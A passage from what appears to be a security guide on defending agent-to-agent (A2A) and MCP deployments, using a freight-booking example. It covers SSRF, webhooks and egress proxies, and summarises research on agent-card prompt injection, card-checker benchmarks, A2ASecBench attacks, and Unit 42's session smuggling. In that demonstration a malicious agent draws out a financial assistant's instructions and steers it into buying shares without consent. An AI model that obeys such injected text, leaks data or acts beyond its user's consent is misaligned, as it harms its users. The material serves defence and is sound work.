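The last line is easy to get wrong because the TLS library needs the name even though the connection uses the address. If a programmer pins the address by writing it into the URL, as in `https://203.0.113.7/a2a`, the certificate check fails because the certificate is for agents.carrier.example. Turning the check off removes the error but lets anyone who can redirect the connection pose as the carrier.

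Step 4 has to look at every address because a DNS answer can contain several. If the check reads only the first, the HTTP library may try another when the first doesn't respond. The ranges to refuse include at least these:

| Kind of address | IPv4 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Private networks | 10.0.0.0/8, 192.168.0.0/16 and 172.16.0.0/12 | fc00::/7 |
| Loopback (the machine itself) | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1 |
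| Link-local (the local network segment, including cloud metadata) | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 |

The number after the slash is how many leading bits all the addresses in the range share. Model Context Protocol's guidance is that developers should not write this check by hand, because one address can be written in many ways. `0177.0.0.1`, `2130706433` and `127.1` can all mean 127.0.0.1, depending on the software. An IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 one, so `::ffff:169.254.169.254` leads to the metadata service without matching any row of the table. ssrfguard extracts the IPv4 address in such cases and compares it with a 60-row table generated from the official registries.

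Redirects need particular care in A2A because most calls are POST requests. With status 307 or 308, an HTTP client that follows the redirect resends the whole request, including the body, to the new address. Many libraries remove the token when the host changes, but they still send the shipment details. A carrier has little reason to redirect a task, so the client should treat a redirect there as an error. A redirect of the card request is more plausible, and the client can repeat the procedure for the new address, provided it is on the same registrable domain.

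Internal agents need an exception to step 4. The exception should cover only the agent's host and port, because allowing all of 10.0.0.0/8 in order to reach one agent exposes everything else on that network.

The procedure adds too little delay to justify skipping it. According to PyPI, the library takes about 4 microseconds to check an ordinary URL, while the HTTP client's own work takes roughly 170. The DNS lookup and address check happen only when the client opens a new connection.

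### The fixes reported in October 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had found all of these flaws.

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query databases and web services. The software cleaned up the values callers supplied, but its HTTP client didn't restrict redirects or check the address it connected to. According to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), a caller who could set part of a path could make the backend return a redirect, which the client followed to an internal or outside address. An allowlist of backends wouldn't have stopped this, because the first request went to an approved one. Many websites have a page that forwards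 visitors to any URL in its parameters, and an attacker could use such a page on carrier.example in the same way.

The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Its record dates from 31 July, two months before the news report, and lists no known exploitation. Google rated its severity 8.0 out of 10, while Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* gives 6.1 under an older version of the scale. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding.

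JPMorgan had a documentation server with two tools that fetched web content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, while the other fetched any URL it received. The bank had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched URLs supplied by callers, so it seems to have introduced the problem itself. Mohiuddin rated the finding medium, and the bank deployed a fix.

An A2A client opens connections to fetch cards, request tokens, download signing keys, send tasks and retrieve files, and its gRPC calls typically go through a different networking library from its HTTP calls. If each function has to run the check itself, somebody will eventually add one that doesn't. It is safer to have one function that runs the check and opens all outgoing connections, and to reject any code change that bypasses it.

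Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, has a module for Google's services. The module's endpoint settings used to accept other hosts, but now accept only Google API hosts. An allowlist is the obvious fix there because the developers know every correct destination. DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, had a harder case because its server for the national open-data platform fetched URLs supplied by others. Public data can be on almost any host, so a short allowlist might make such a server useless. It has to rely on the address and redirect checks instead. The fifth organisation was the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia.

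A check can itself be flawed. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, disclosed on 2 December, in the two functions meant to validate URLs and resolved addresses. The flaw scored 9.2, and version 1.2.0 fixes it. Developers can test their own check with a DNS server that changes its answer between lookups, an approved host that redirects to 127.0.0.1, and unusual spellings of loopback addresses. All three attempts should fail.

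Rebinding can also work against a server on an employee's own computer. The employee opens a page on evil.test, the attacker changes that name's address to 127.0.0.1, and the browser sends the page's next requests to the local server. The server can detect this because the requests still carry the host name evil.test. OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) records that Google's Toolbox had no way to check the host name before version 0.25.0, which added a list of allowed hosts. That list restricts incoming requests, so it did not address the outgoing redirects that Google fixed later.

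### Is "protocol pivoting" a new attack?

Mohiuddin argued in May that the flaw was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five fixes fit that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is. One researcher was looking for it, and an estimate would also have to count the servers he tested and found sound.

*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from the same month, makes a larger claim. It presents a "new attack class" in which an attacker gets in through one agent protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to reach something available only through another. For example, the purchasing agent might use an MCP tool to read a web page that contains hidden instructions. If the agent follows them and sends the carrier a booking over A2A, the carrier receives a properly authenticated order without the attacker having to break A2A.

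*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in June, is more restrained. It calls protocol pivoting a pattern of lateral movement, the long-established term for an intruder moving from one system to the next, and leaves the subject for further analysis. Bishop Fox is more sceptical about novelty in general and describes SSRF in MCP servers as an old web vulnerability "in new packaging". Google's record also lists its flaw under the ordinary SSRF category.

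The attack path is plausible, but the October fixes are weak evidence for a new class of attack. In each reported case, the fault was an unchecked request from one MCP server, and the attack needed no second protocol. Each step in the freight example has an older name, such as prompt injection or lateral movement. The term doesn't change what a developer has to do about SSRF, but it may be useful to a security team that reviews its MCP tools and A2A calls separately, since neither review would cover the path between them.

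### Webhooks

A webhook makes the carrier's server connect to an address that the buyer chose, so the carrier must follow the same procedure as a client. protoLabsAI's *A2A protocol*, documentation for an agent template, lists addresses that a malicious caller might register, including those of the cloud metadata service, a router and a database on the same container network.

The caller also supplies the credential for each update, so an attacker can influence the `Authorization` header as well as the destination. Docs.rs' *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* documents a Rust library that rejects private and loopback webhook addresses and cleans the credential so that a caller can't use it to insert extra HTTP headers.

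The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says remote agents SHOULD validate webhook URLs, but the private and loopback ranges it lists are all IPv4. It also tells agents to reject localhost and link-local addresses, which a careful developer would extend to `::1` and `fe80::/10`, but nothing in the guidance points to `fc00::/7`, the private range of IPv6. A developer who copied the list into code would leave an IPv6 internal network open. HTTPS is also only a SHOULD for webhooks, and a carrier that accepts `http://` loses the protection that certificates give against rebinding. The specification is stricter about links to files, which implementations MUST validate against SSRF, but that requirement is in the registration form for A2A's media type, where few developers will look.

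Timing is a bigger problem for webhooks than for ordinary calls. If the carrier checks the address only when the buyer registers it, an attacker has until the next update to change the DNS record, which could be days. The carrier should resolve and check the name again whenever it opens a connection to deliver an update, and connect to the address it has just checked. protoLabsAI's template resolves the name once and rejects private addresses, but its documentation says this isn't a full defence against rebinding.

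Address checks don't help if the webhook belongs to a third party on the public internet. *A2A push notifications*, by Svix, which sells webhook delivery, points out that A2A has no handshake to prove that the caller owns the address. An attacker could start many tasks and direct all the updates at one victim. For known partners, the carrier can store the permitted webhook host, such as `hooks.buyer.example`, in the partner's allowlist entry and refuse anything else. For unknown callers, it could first send a random value to the address and wait for the receiver to return it. Both sides would have to agree on that step, since A2A doesn't define it.

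### What the A2A software leaves to developers

In March 2026, the developer amit-raut proposed a code change called *fix(security)* and reported that the official Python SDK used the service URL from a card without validating it. The change would have rejected cards with internal addresses. A maintainer objected that the protocol allows agents at internal addresses and that the SDK doesn't discover agents by itself, so each developer has to decide which cards to trust.

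The objection is reasonable for a library that many companies use entirely inside their own networks. But every developer who accepts outside cards then has to build the same protection, and the proposed code shows how hard that is. The report's own fix for SSRF resolved the host name and checked the addresses but did not return them, so the later connection would have looked the name up again, leaving it open to DNS rebinding.

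ishymko, another maintainer, set out a better design in *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection*. One validator would serve both cards and webhooks. Developers could choose its rules, including exceptions for their own networks, and it would return the checked addresses so that the client could connect to them. The task describes work still to be done, so anyone who relies on the SDK for this should confirm what their version does.

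### An outgoing proxy

Companies sometimes put the rule in the agent's instructions instead, for example by telling the model to contact only approved hauliers. But the model also reads cards and replies that an attacker may have written, and it may follow the attacker's text. Even a model that always followed the rule couldn't enforce it, because the model only writes a URL. The software around it looks up the name and follows redirects, usually without showing the model the resulting address or the redirects. Syed therefore requires MCP servers to treat every parameter from a model as untrusted, and recommends that the operating system or container restrict outgoing connections regardless of what the application checks. Rhumb's *MCP fetch tools need egress policy before they need better prompts* (2026) makes the same argument in its title ("egress" means outgoing traffic).

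An outgoing proxy enforces the restriction for every program on the agent's machine:

1. A firewall blocks all connections from the machine except those to the proxy.
2. The agent's software asks the proxy to connect to `agents.carrier.example:443`.
3. The proxy identifies the agent and looks up the host in that agent's allowlist.
4. The proxy resolves the name, rejects internal addresses and connects to one that passed.
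5. The agent and the carrier perform their TLS handshake through the proxy, which passes the encrypted data along.

A forgotten function like the one in JPMorgan's server can't get around this, because the firewall drops its connection. The carrier's certificate and mutual TLS still work, since the proxy doesn't decrypt anything. The firewall should also block direct DNS queries to the internet. Otherwise, a compromised agent could send a customer number to the attacker's DNS server by looking up a name such as `customer-4471.evil.test`, without opening a web connection.

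When a program connects through a proxy, the proxy does the DNS lookup, so the proxy must also check the address. For this reason, ssrfguard refuses to work through a proxy. Smokescreen, which the Model Context Protocol recommends, is a proxy with this check built in. Bishop Fox also suggests running the program in a container with no route to internal services, so that an attacker who gets past the check still can't reach them.

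What the proxy can block depends on whether it decrypts the traffic:

| Request | Proxy that passes encrypted data | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| To a host that isn't on the list | blocks it | blocks it |
| To a listed name that resolves to an internal address | blocks it | blocks it |
| To another customer's path on a listed host | lets it through | can block it |
| To a listed host, with confidential data in the body | lets it through | can block data it recognises |
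| From an employee's browser on another network | never receives it | never receives it |

Without decryption, the proxy can see the host name, the port, and how much data passes and when. It can't distinguish a request for a quote from a booking. It also can't check the host name inside the encrypted request, which may differ from the one the agent gave the proxy. Some shared hosting networks route requests by that inner name, so a request sent over a connection to an approved name may reach another customer's site.

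Decryption solves these problems but interferes with mutual TLS, because the proxy needs a client certificate for each agent. It also gives one machine access to every token and message, which makes the proxy a valuable target. For most calls to a few regular partners, a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic is enough, provided the functions that build the requests limit the data the model can send. A decrypting proxy is more useful for hosts with many customers, such as storage services, where the account in the request matters as much as the host.

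The browser row in the table covers attacks like ForcedLeak. If an employee's browser loads an image linked in the agent's answer, the request doesn't pass through the agent's proxy. Requests from tools that run on a vendor's servers don't pass through it either. The company has to restrict the browser's requests with a content security policy for the page that displays the agent's answers, and the hosted tools' requests with the vendor's network settings.

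## What an approved and authenticated agent can still do

An agent can pass every check on its domain, keys and network address and still give false information or try to manipulate its caller. Those checks identify the haulier, but they don't cover what its agent writes. The buyer's language model reads that text, first in the card and then in the replies.

### Card text that steers the choice

A command in a card's description may steer the model that chooses between agents. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. LevelBlue, a security company, built a client to pick the most appropriate agent and showed that the wording of one card could steer its choice. The chosen agent then receives the user's data and can return false results. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes the same weakness, and a conference talk, *One Agent to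 Rule Them All*, calls it a backdoor into the client's instructions.

Text in an agent's card can influence a model without looking like a command. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a public card at emc2ai.io whose description includes, among boasts about accuracy, the statement that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. A model ranking agents may follow this as an instruction, though most people would take it for advertising.

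The buyer can avoid most of this risk with a regular partner. The allowlist entry already records which skills the buyer uses, so the program doesn't need to show the card's descriptions to the model. An agent searching among unfamiliar agents has little information besides those descriptions.

### What a card checker can catch

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested whether software can spot manipulative cards before the client's model acts on them. They started with the 310 cards from their survey of 36.1 million domains. The two reviewers had first labelled the cards independently and agreed on 300. They disagreed on whether the other ten were benign or suspicious, and settled those by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

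The researchers also listed ten attacks and planted each one in 60 of the benign cards. The last two columns show how many of the altered cards the strongest and weakest of nine language models caught.

| Attack | What the card contains | GPT-5.5 | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | open commands to the client's model | 100% | 52% |
| Ranking manipulation | boasts and unsupported figures | 100% | 23% |
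| Evaluator manipulation | text asking a security checker for a good verdict | 97% | 20% |
| Skill deception | skills that differ from what the agent does | 98% | 13% |
| Skill chaining | skills that are harmless alone but not together | 98% | 28% |
| Out-of-context skills | skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose | 95% | 18% |
| Unicode tricks | look-alike or alternative characters that disguise instructions | 100% | 43% |
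| Context pollution | harmless filler that buries an instruction | 92% | 58% |
| URL pivot | addresses that lead somewhere unexpected | 93% | 53% |
| Metadata gaps | missing or contradictory details | 97% | 27% |

Their checker, SECCARD, has three parts. The first rejects any card that lacks any of the eight fields A2A requires. The second uses fixed rules to add points for warning signs such as commands, superlatives, private addresses and very long descriptions. A card with 3 to 7 points is rated suspicious, and one with 8 or more is rated malicious. The third is a language model that judges the card. It has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can cause a wrong verdict but can't make it do anything else.

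The judge receives at most the first 6 KB of the card. More than 95% of the real cards fit within that limit, but an attacker could put instructions after it, so a client should reject longer cards or truncate its own copy at the same point. The fields listed for the judge include `url`, from older cards, but not `supportedInterfaces`, which anyone building a similar checker for version 1.0 should add.

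The published tests cover only the judge, and the researchers leave it to each user to decide how to combine its verdict with the rules. On the real cards, they counted the 28 suspicious and malicious ones together as untrusted. Four of the nine models show the range of results:

| Judge | Untrusted cards caught, of 28 | Benign cards flagged, of 282 | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% |
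| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 18% |

GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the untrusted cards and raised false alarms on 5.0% of the benign ones. That makes 25 correct alarms out of 39, or 64%. The figure depends heavily on how many bad cards there are. Suppose only 1 card in 310 were bad and the model's rates stayed the same:

```text
correct alarms:  1 × 0.893  = 0.89
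false alarms:  309 × 0.05   = 15.45
share correct: 0.89 / (0.89 + 15.45) = about 5%
```

Only about one alarm in 18 would then be real, and an employee who had to review them all would soon stop reading carefully. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, about 27% of alarms would be real, but that model missed nearly a third of the planted attacks.

GPT-5.5 did best on the planted attacks, catching 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagging 1 of the 60 originals (1.7%). All nine models had lower false-alarm rates on these 60 originals than on the full set of benign cards. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 5.0% of the originals and 25.9% of the full set. The researchers picked the 60 at random from the same benign cards, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so a buyer should plan for the higher rates found on the full set.

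In a third test, the models judged 260 hostile cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They caught between 25.8% (Mistral Nemo) and 92.3% (GPT-5.5) of the cards. The set had no benign cards, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. None of the three tests included an attacker who adapts to the checker. A real attacker could try different wordings on the same models before publishing a card.

The reviewers labelled the text of each card rather than the agent's behaviour, so a fraudster with a plain, modest card would count as benign, and an honest firm with boastful marketing might count as suspicious. A checker like this is useful for sorting unknown sellers, but a good verdict doesn't justify sending a seller confidential data.

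### Attacks on the official A2A samples

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents can do to each other once a call is under way. Using the A2A project's sample code, the researchers built a system in which a host agent passes a user's requests to three remote agents, and adapted it for travel, healthcare and finance. The benchmark's 1,800 tasks are 300 ordinary requests and 1,500 attacks of five kinds. The researchers measured a sixth attack, capability cloaking, by its effect on the ordinary requests. They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails in place, a product that filters what goes into and comes out of a model.

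| Attack | What the attacker does | Success | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | offers near-copies of a real card | 82–83% | not tested |
| Capability cloaking | publishes a harmless card for an agent with hidden functions | 100% | not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | starts many tasks and never supplies the input they need | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | words a request so that agents pass it back and forth | 100% | 66–73% |
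| Agent-side request forgery | sends a link to an internal address, a form of SSRF | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | returns a document with a script in it | 100% | 91–94% |

The spoofing figure is less alarming than it looks, because the model had to find the one real card among about ten, and a random choice would be wrong about 90% of the time. With three fakes, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 75% for random guessing. Some of the fakes differed from the original only in a version number or one true-or-false setting, so nobody could have recognised them without already knowing the original. The result is a good argument for identifying partners by exact host or stored key instead of asking a model to judge.

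Capability cloaking is a better test of what an approved agent can still do, because the agent's card is valid and the deception starts only after the call. One remote agent had instructions to invent its answers and multiply the numbers by 100 to 1,000. The score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The researchers recorded that the system never detected the fabrication, even though the agent also had instructions to label its output as fabricated.

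In the flooding, looping and request-forgery attacks, the caller targets the remote agents. A carrier therefore needs protection from its approved customers too, since one of them may have a compromised agent. Li and colleagues recommend limiting how many unfinished tasks each caller may leave waiting and how many times agents may pass a task along.

The researchers measured the 100% rates on sample code with its default safeguards, not on a hardened commercial service. They counted the script attack as a success once the marked document reached the client agent, so the test doesn't show that a browser would have run the script. They placed the filter between the user and the front end, where it couldn't inspect the messages between agents. A filter on those messages might do better.

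### Instructions hidden in replies

A remote agent can also attack over several messages. A2A lets it pause a task to ask for more input. For example, a freight agent might ask whether a lorry needs a tail lift. In October 2025, Unit 42 showed how a malicious agent could misuse such a conversation, a technique it called agent session smuggling. In the demonstration, the client was a financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio, and it asked the malicious remote agent, a research assistant, for market news.

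In the first of two trials, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually giving away its instructions, a list of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second trial, the research assistant slipped in instructions to use a tool for buying shares, and the financial assistant bought ten without the user's consent. The news summary arrived as expected both times. The exchange was visible in the developer's interface, but an ordinary user would probably have seen only the final answer.

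Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and hadn't seen criminals use the attack. Two successful trials show the attack is possible, but they don't establish a success rate. In freight, the questions could be about the buyer's budget or the prices rival hauliers have offered, and each would sound like normal negotiation.

The damage can also spread beyond the two agents. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues) studies attacks in which one compromised agent exploits other agents' trust to pass on malicious instructions. If the purchasing agent copies text containing such instructions from the freight agent's reply into a request to a customs broker, the broker's agent receives them from a customer it trusts.

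### When a trusted partner is compromised

The theft of data through Drift in 2025 shows what an attacker can do from inside an approved partner. Drift was a website chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft, and customers gave it OAuth tokens to connect it to their Salesforce accounts. It didn't use A2A, but as with a buyer and a carrier, one company's software had standing permission to call another's.

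According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

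One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | the attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 13–16 August | they examine what data it holds and how much they can download at once |
| 17 August, 11:11–11:15 | they copy the text of customer support cases, then delete the record of the job |
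| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

An allowlist would not have stopped this attack, since Cloudflare had approved Drift and the credential was genuine. Sender-constrained tokens might have stopped it, because the attackers used the tokens from servers they had rented. But they had already broken into Drift's cloud systems, so they might also have been able to take or use the private keys that such tokens require.

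Little research covers how to limit this kind of damage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, found 44 works that mainly evaluate that security. Of these, 42 tested an attack or a failure, but only 16 of the 42 also tested a defence. Much of the evidence for the measures below therefore comes from incidents.

### Sending less data

An attacker inside a partner's systems can't steal data that the buyer never sent. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had been copying requests at three AI hosting companies, in one case since mid-July. The companies received the requests through a service called OpenRouter. The security company Dragos discovered the theft by sending about two million prompts containing unique links and passwords and watching for anyone using them. None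 of the companies knew until Dragos told them.

Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting meant to stop providers from storing them. The setting made no difference, because the attackers copied the data as it arrived. A carrier's promise to delete shipment details after each quote would not prevent this kind of theft either.

Free text needs the most care. Cloudflare didn't ask customers for passwords or keys in support cases, but some had pasted them in, and the company found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. A quote function with fixed fields avoids this problem for the first request, but the model will answer the remote agent's follow-up questions in free text unless the program restricts those answers too. The program can let the model answer from a short list of approved facts, such as the pallets' weight, and send any other question to the freight desk.

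It also helps to start a new conversation for each partner. The financial assistant could reveal the user's earlier conversation only because the same model had that conversation in its context. A model with only one shipment in its context can't reveal another haulier's prices.

Some tasks need more information than a freight quote does. In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi test personal assistants that deal with outside companies in travel, property and insurance, using 611 attacks on privacy and 253 on security. They point out that an assistant has to share some information to be useful, and that every exchange gives an attacker another opening. An insurer's agent may have good reason to ask about a customer's health, so a fixed list of fields won't always determine what the assistant should share.

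### Permissions for each skill

The Drift thefts also show why the scope of a permission matters. Some customers had also connected Drift to their email. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens for these email connections, but could reach only the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected. In Cloudflare's Salesforce account, by contrast, the stolen credential let the attackers list every type of record and download the text of the support cases in bulk.

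The carrier can apply this by giving the buyer's quoting agent a token that only covers quotes. The buyer also has to restrict its own agent, because a hostile reply can make that agent use any tool it has. Reading market news doesn't require the ability to buy shares. If the financial assistant had passed the news request to a separate model without the share-buying tool, the attack in the second trial would have failed at that point.

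### Treating replies as untrusted input

The buyer's program can reduce each reply to the few values it needs before any model with access to tools sees it. If the carrier returns structured data, ordinary code can read it. Otherwise, a model without tools can extract the values:

```python
def read_quote(reply):
    raw = extract(reply, ["price_eur", "collection_date"])  # model without tools
    price = Decimal(raw["price_eur"])
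    day = date.fromisoformat(raw["collection_date"])
    if not 100 <= price <= 5000 or day < date.today():
        raise NeedsReview(reply)
    return Quote(price, day)
```

Instructions in the reply may still make the extracting model return a wrong price or date, but they can do nothing worse, because the program that makes bookings never receives the text. The range check would catch a price multiplied by 100, but not one that was 10% too high. To catch that, the buyer has to compare quotes from several hauliers. The program should also remove scripts from documents before displaying them.

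Unit 42 recommends a different check: comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the conversation if the subject changes. It published no measurements of this check. The check would probably have flagged an order for shares in a conversation that began with a request for news, but a patient attacker can keep the questions on topic.

### Approval for consequential actions

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence, provided the request reaches the person by a route that the model can't influence, such as a notification on the employee's phone. The program should fill in the haulier's domain, the amount and the goods from the order it is about to send, because a hostile reply could influence a summary written by the model.

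Nobody has measured how many attacks human approval would stop in calls between companies. People tend to approve whatever appears if they see too many requests, as Anthropic found with its coding agent. The buyer could let small bookings with regular hauliers go through without approval, and require it above a set value or whenever the delivery address is new. Approval wouldn't have helped in Unit 42's first trial, because the assistant leaked the data by answering questions, which wouldn't have needed approval.

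### Revoking access in time

The attackers copied Cloudflare's support cases in a little over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, which ended the access but couldn't recover the data. Cloudflare had a better chance of stopping the theft in the four and a half days between the first login and the copying, when somebody might have noticed Drift's credential running unfamiliar queries. Cloudflare now advises companies to watch for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places.

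A volume limit works even when nobody is monitoring the bookings. If the buyer normally makes twenty bookings a day, the carrier can hold the fiftieth until someone phones the freight desk. Short-lived access tokens help less if the thief also has a refresh token, which a program uses to get new ones. Salesloft had to revoke both access and refresh tokens.

Each company should be able to cut off a partner without waiting for the partner to act. For the buyer, this means suspending the allowlist entry, rejecting the partner's credentials, closing open connections and cancelling unfinished tasks. If the purchasing agent keeps notes between tasks, the buyer should also delete any that came from the compromised partner, because the agent could later follow instructions stored in them.

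Partners also need to warn each other quickly. Cloudflare learned of the problem three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens, and in that time the attackers could search the stolen text for passwords. The carrier's contract with the buyer could require such warnings within a set number of hours.

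## Putting the checks in order, and which ones fail together

Suppose the buyer's agent wants to book a lorry for the twelve pallets, and both firms have set up every defence covered so far. Some checks run once, when the firms open the account, and others run each time the client downloads the card or sends a request.

| Check | Input | Decision | If it fails | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
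| Confirm the partner | the contract and a phone number from it | is carrier.example really the haulier's domain? | no allowlist entry | onboarding and each review |
| Exchange keys | the carrier's card key, CA and token issuer, and the buyer's CA | do both firms read out the same values by phone? | no account | onboarding and each key change |
| Look up the entry | the domain the agent wants to call | is there an entry, in date and not suspended? | no connection | each card refresh and each request |
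| Verify the card | the card from the stored address | does the stored key verify it? | reject the card and tell the entry's owner | each card refresh |
| Compare addresses | every address in the card | does the entry list it? | reject the whole card | each card refresh |
| Check permission | the skill, data and price in the request | does the entry allow them? | don't send, or ask a person | each request |
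| Get a token | the stored issuer | does the server's metadata name that issuer? | no call | when the last token expires |
| Open the connection | a host name from the entry | are all its addresses public, and does the certificate lead to the CA stored for that host? | close the connection | each new connection, including those for cards and tokens |
| Admit the caller | the client certificate and token | do both belong to the buyer, and does the token cover bookings? | the carrier answers 401 or 403 | each request |
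| Read the reply | the carrier's answer | are the price and date present and plausible? | send it to the freight desk | each reply |

For a regular partner, checking addresses against the exact hosts in the partner's entry replaces the looser domain match. The domain match is still useful for sellers without an entry, if the buyer lets its agent ask them for public prices.

When a check fails, the software shouldn't try a weaker method instead. If it used the card's `tokenUrl` whenever it couldn't download the issuer's metadata, an attacker with a forged card would only have to block that download.

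### Why the order matters

The allowlist lookup comes before the card download because the download can trigger SSRF, and the card's text may reach the language model before a later check rejects the card.

The buyer records the token issuer at onboarding, and the stored CA has to cover the login server, because no later check can undo the leak of a secret. If the buyer stores a CA only for agents.carrier.example, an attacker who has hijacked the whole domain can collect the secret at login.carrier.example before the agent connects to the protected host. Logging in with a client certificate also prevents this.

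In the Agentic AI Foundation's account of Eon's system, an administrator onboards an agent by pasting in its URL and credentials. The software then imports the agent's skills from its card, and the agent can receive the next question. For an outside partner, the administrator should also record the issuer at this point.

AGNTCY notes that a card can also list the permissions each skill needs. The buyer's software should still use its own records to decide which scope to request. Otherwise, an altered card could make the software request a booking token when it only needs a quote.

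The address check has to run at connection time because a DNS answer can change a second later. Permissions also go out of date, though more slowly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, warns that when software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In its example, an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support system and reaches account functions while the agent keeps relying on cached permissions. The buyer's software should look up the partner's entry again for every request, so that a suspension takes effect at once.

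A gateway can change a card before the client checks its signatures. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that version 0.10.0 of its vendor's own product, AISIX, rewrites the addresses in a card but leaves the old signatures in place. The signatures then fail because they cover the original addresses. The client has to verify the card before such a gateway changes it, or let the gateway verify it and trust the result. An engineer who sees only the failed signatures may be tempted to turn verification off.

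The order of checks also matters for the carrier if several customers share one service URL. In A2A version 1.0, a card can include a `tenant` value for the client to repeat in each request, and the server uses it to select the customer's workspace. Any caller can copy another customer's value, so the carrier must first authenticate the caller and then check that the value belongs to that caller. The same article recommends rejecting the request if the URL path, the token and the `tenant` value point to different customers.

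### Which defence stops which attack

The next table assumes the stronger version of each defence. The buyer has stored the carrier's card-signing key and the CA for its login and service hosts, and the carrier has stored the buyer's CA. Tokens are bound to the client certificate. "Allowlist" means only comparing exact host names, and "connection control" means the address and redirect checks.

| Attack | Domain match | Signed card | Mutual TLS | Bound token | Allowlist | Connection control |
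|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike domain | nothing | helps | helps | helps | stops | nothing |
| Altered card in a registry | helps | stops | helps | helps | helps | nothing |
| Hijacked domain with a fresh certificate | nothing | helps | stops | helps | nothing | nothing |
| Lapsed allowed domain | nothing | helps | stops | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Stolen token | nothing | nothing | helps | stops | nothing | nothing |
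| Stolen client key | nothing | nothing | nothing | helps | nothing | nothing |
| Redirect to an internal address | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | helps | stops |
| Compromised partner | nothing | nothing | nothing | helps | nothing | helps |

Stored keys and CAs stop a look-alike domain only if the client refuses every company for which it has no stored key or CA. Binding the buyer's token prevents the impostor from reusing it, but the impostor still receives the shipment details.

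If an attacker changes the service URL in a card to one that leads to evil.test, the domain match and the allowlist catch it. Neither check detects a changed description that steers the model's choice. Mutual TLS blocks the connection to the false server, but only after the model has read the card.

A signed card gives limited protection against a hijacked domain. The attacker can serve the carrier's genuine card, with its valid signature, because that card already sends clients to agents.carrier.example, which now leads to the attacker's server. The signature only prevents the attacker from editing the card, for example to remove the requirement for a client certificate.

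Bound tokens help in a hijack because the real carrier is still in business and would accept a stolen bearer token. If the carrier has let the domain lapse, there may be no service left to accept one. That row lists "nothing" for the allowlist because the host name still matches.

Mutual TLS doesn't stop a partner from using a stolen token. A bound token helps against a stolen client key only if the agent logs in with a separate credential.

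An allowlist doesn't fully stop hostile redirects, because a listed host may send one. Mutual TLS gives no protection if the redirect leads to a plain `http://` address.

No defence in the table fully stops a compromised partner. Binding the buyer's token prevents the attacker from using it at other companies, and connection control blocks links in replies that lead to internal machines.

The domain match doesn't fully stop any of the eight attacks. It is still worth having, since it takes a few lines of code and catches the simplest kind of altered card.

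### One takeover can defeat four checks

A buyer that has several defences may assume that an attacker must defeat them one at a time. Suppose an attacker gets into the carrier's account at its domain registrar and changes the DNS records for carrier.example. Four checks now pass:

- **Domain match.** The card and the service URL are both on carrier.example, as before.
- **Ordinary server certificate.** The attacker controls the DNS records, so a public CA will issue a real certificate.
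- **Signing key fetched from the domain.** The attacker publishes a new key at keys.carrier.example. A separate, well-protected key server doesn't help, because its name now leads elsewhere.
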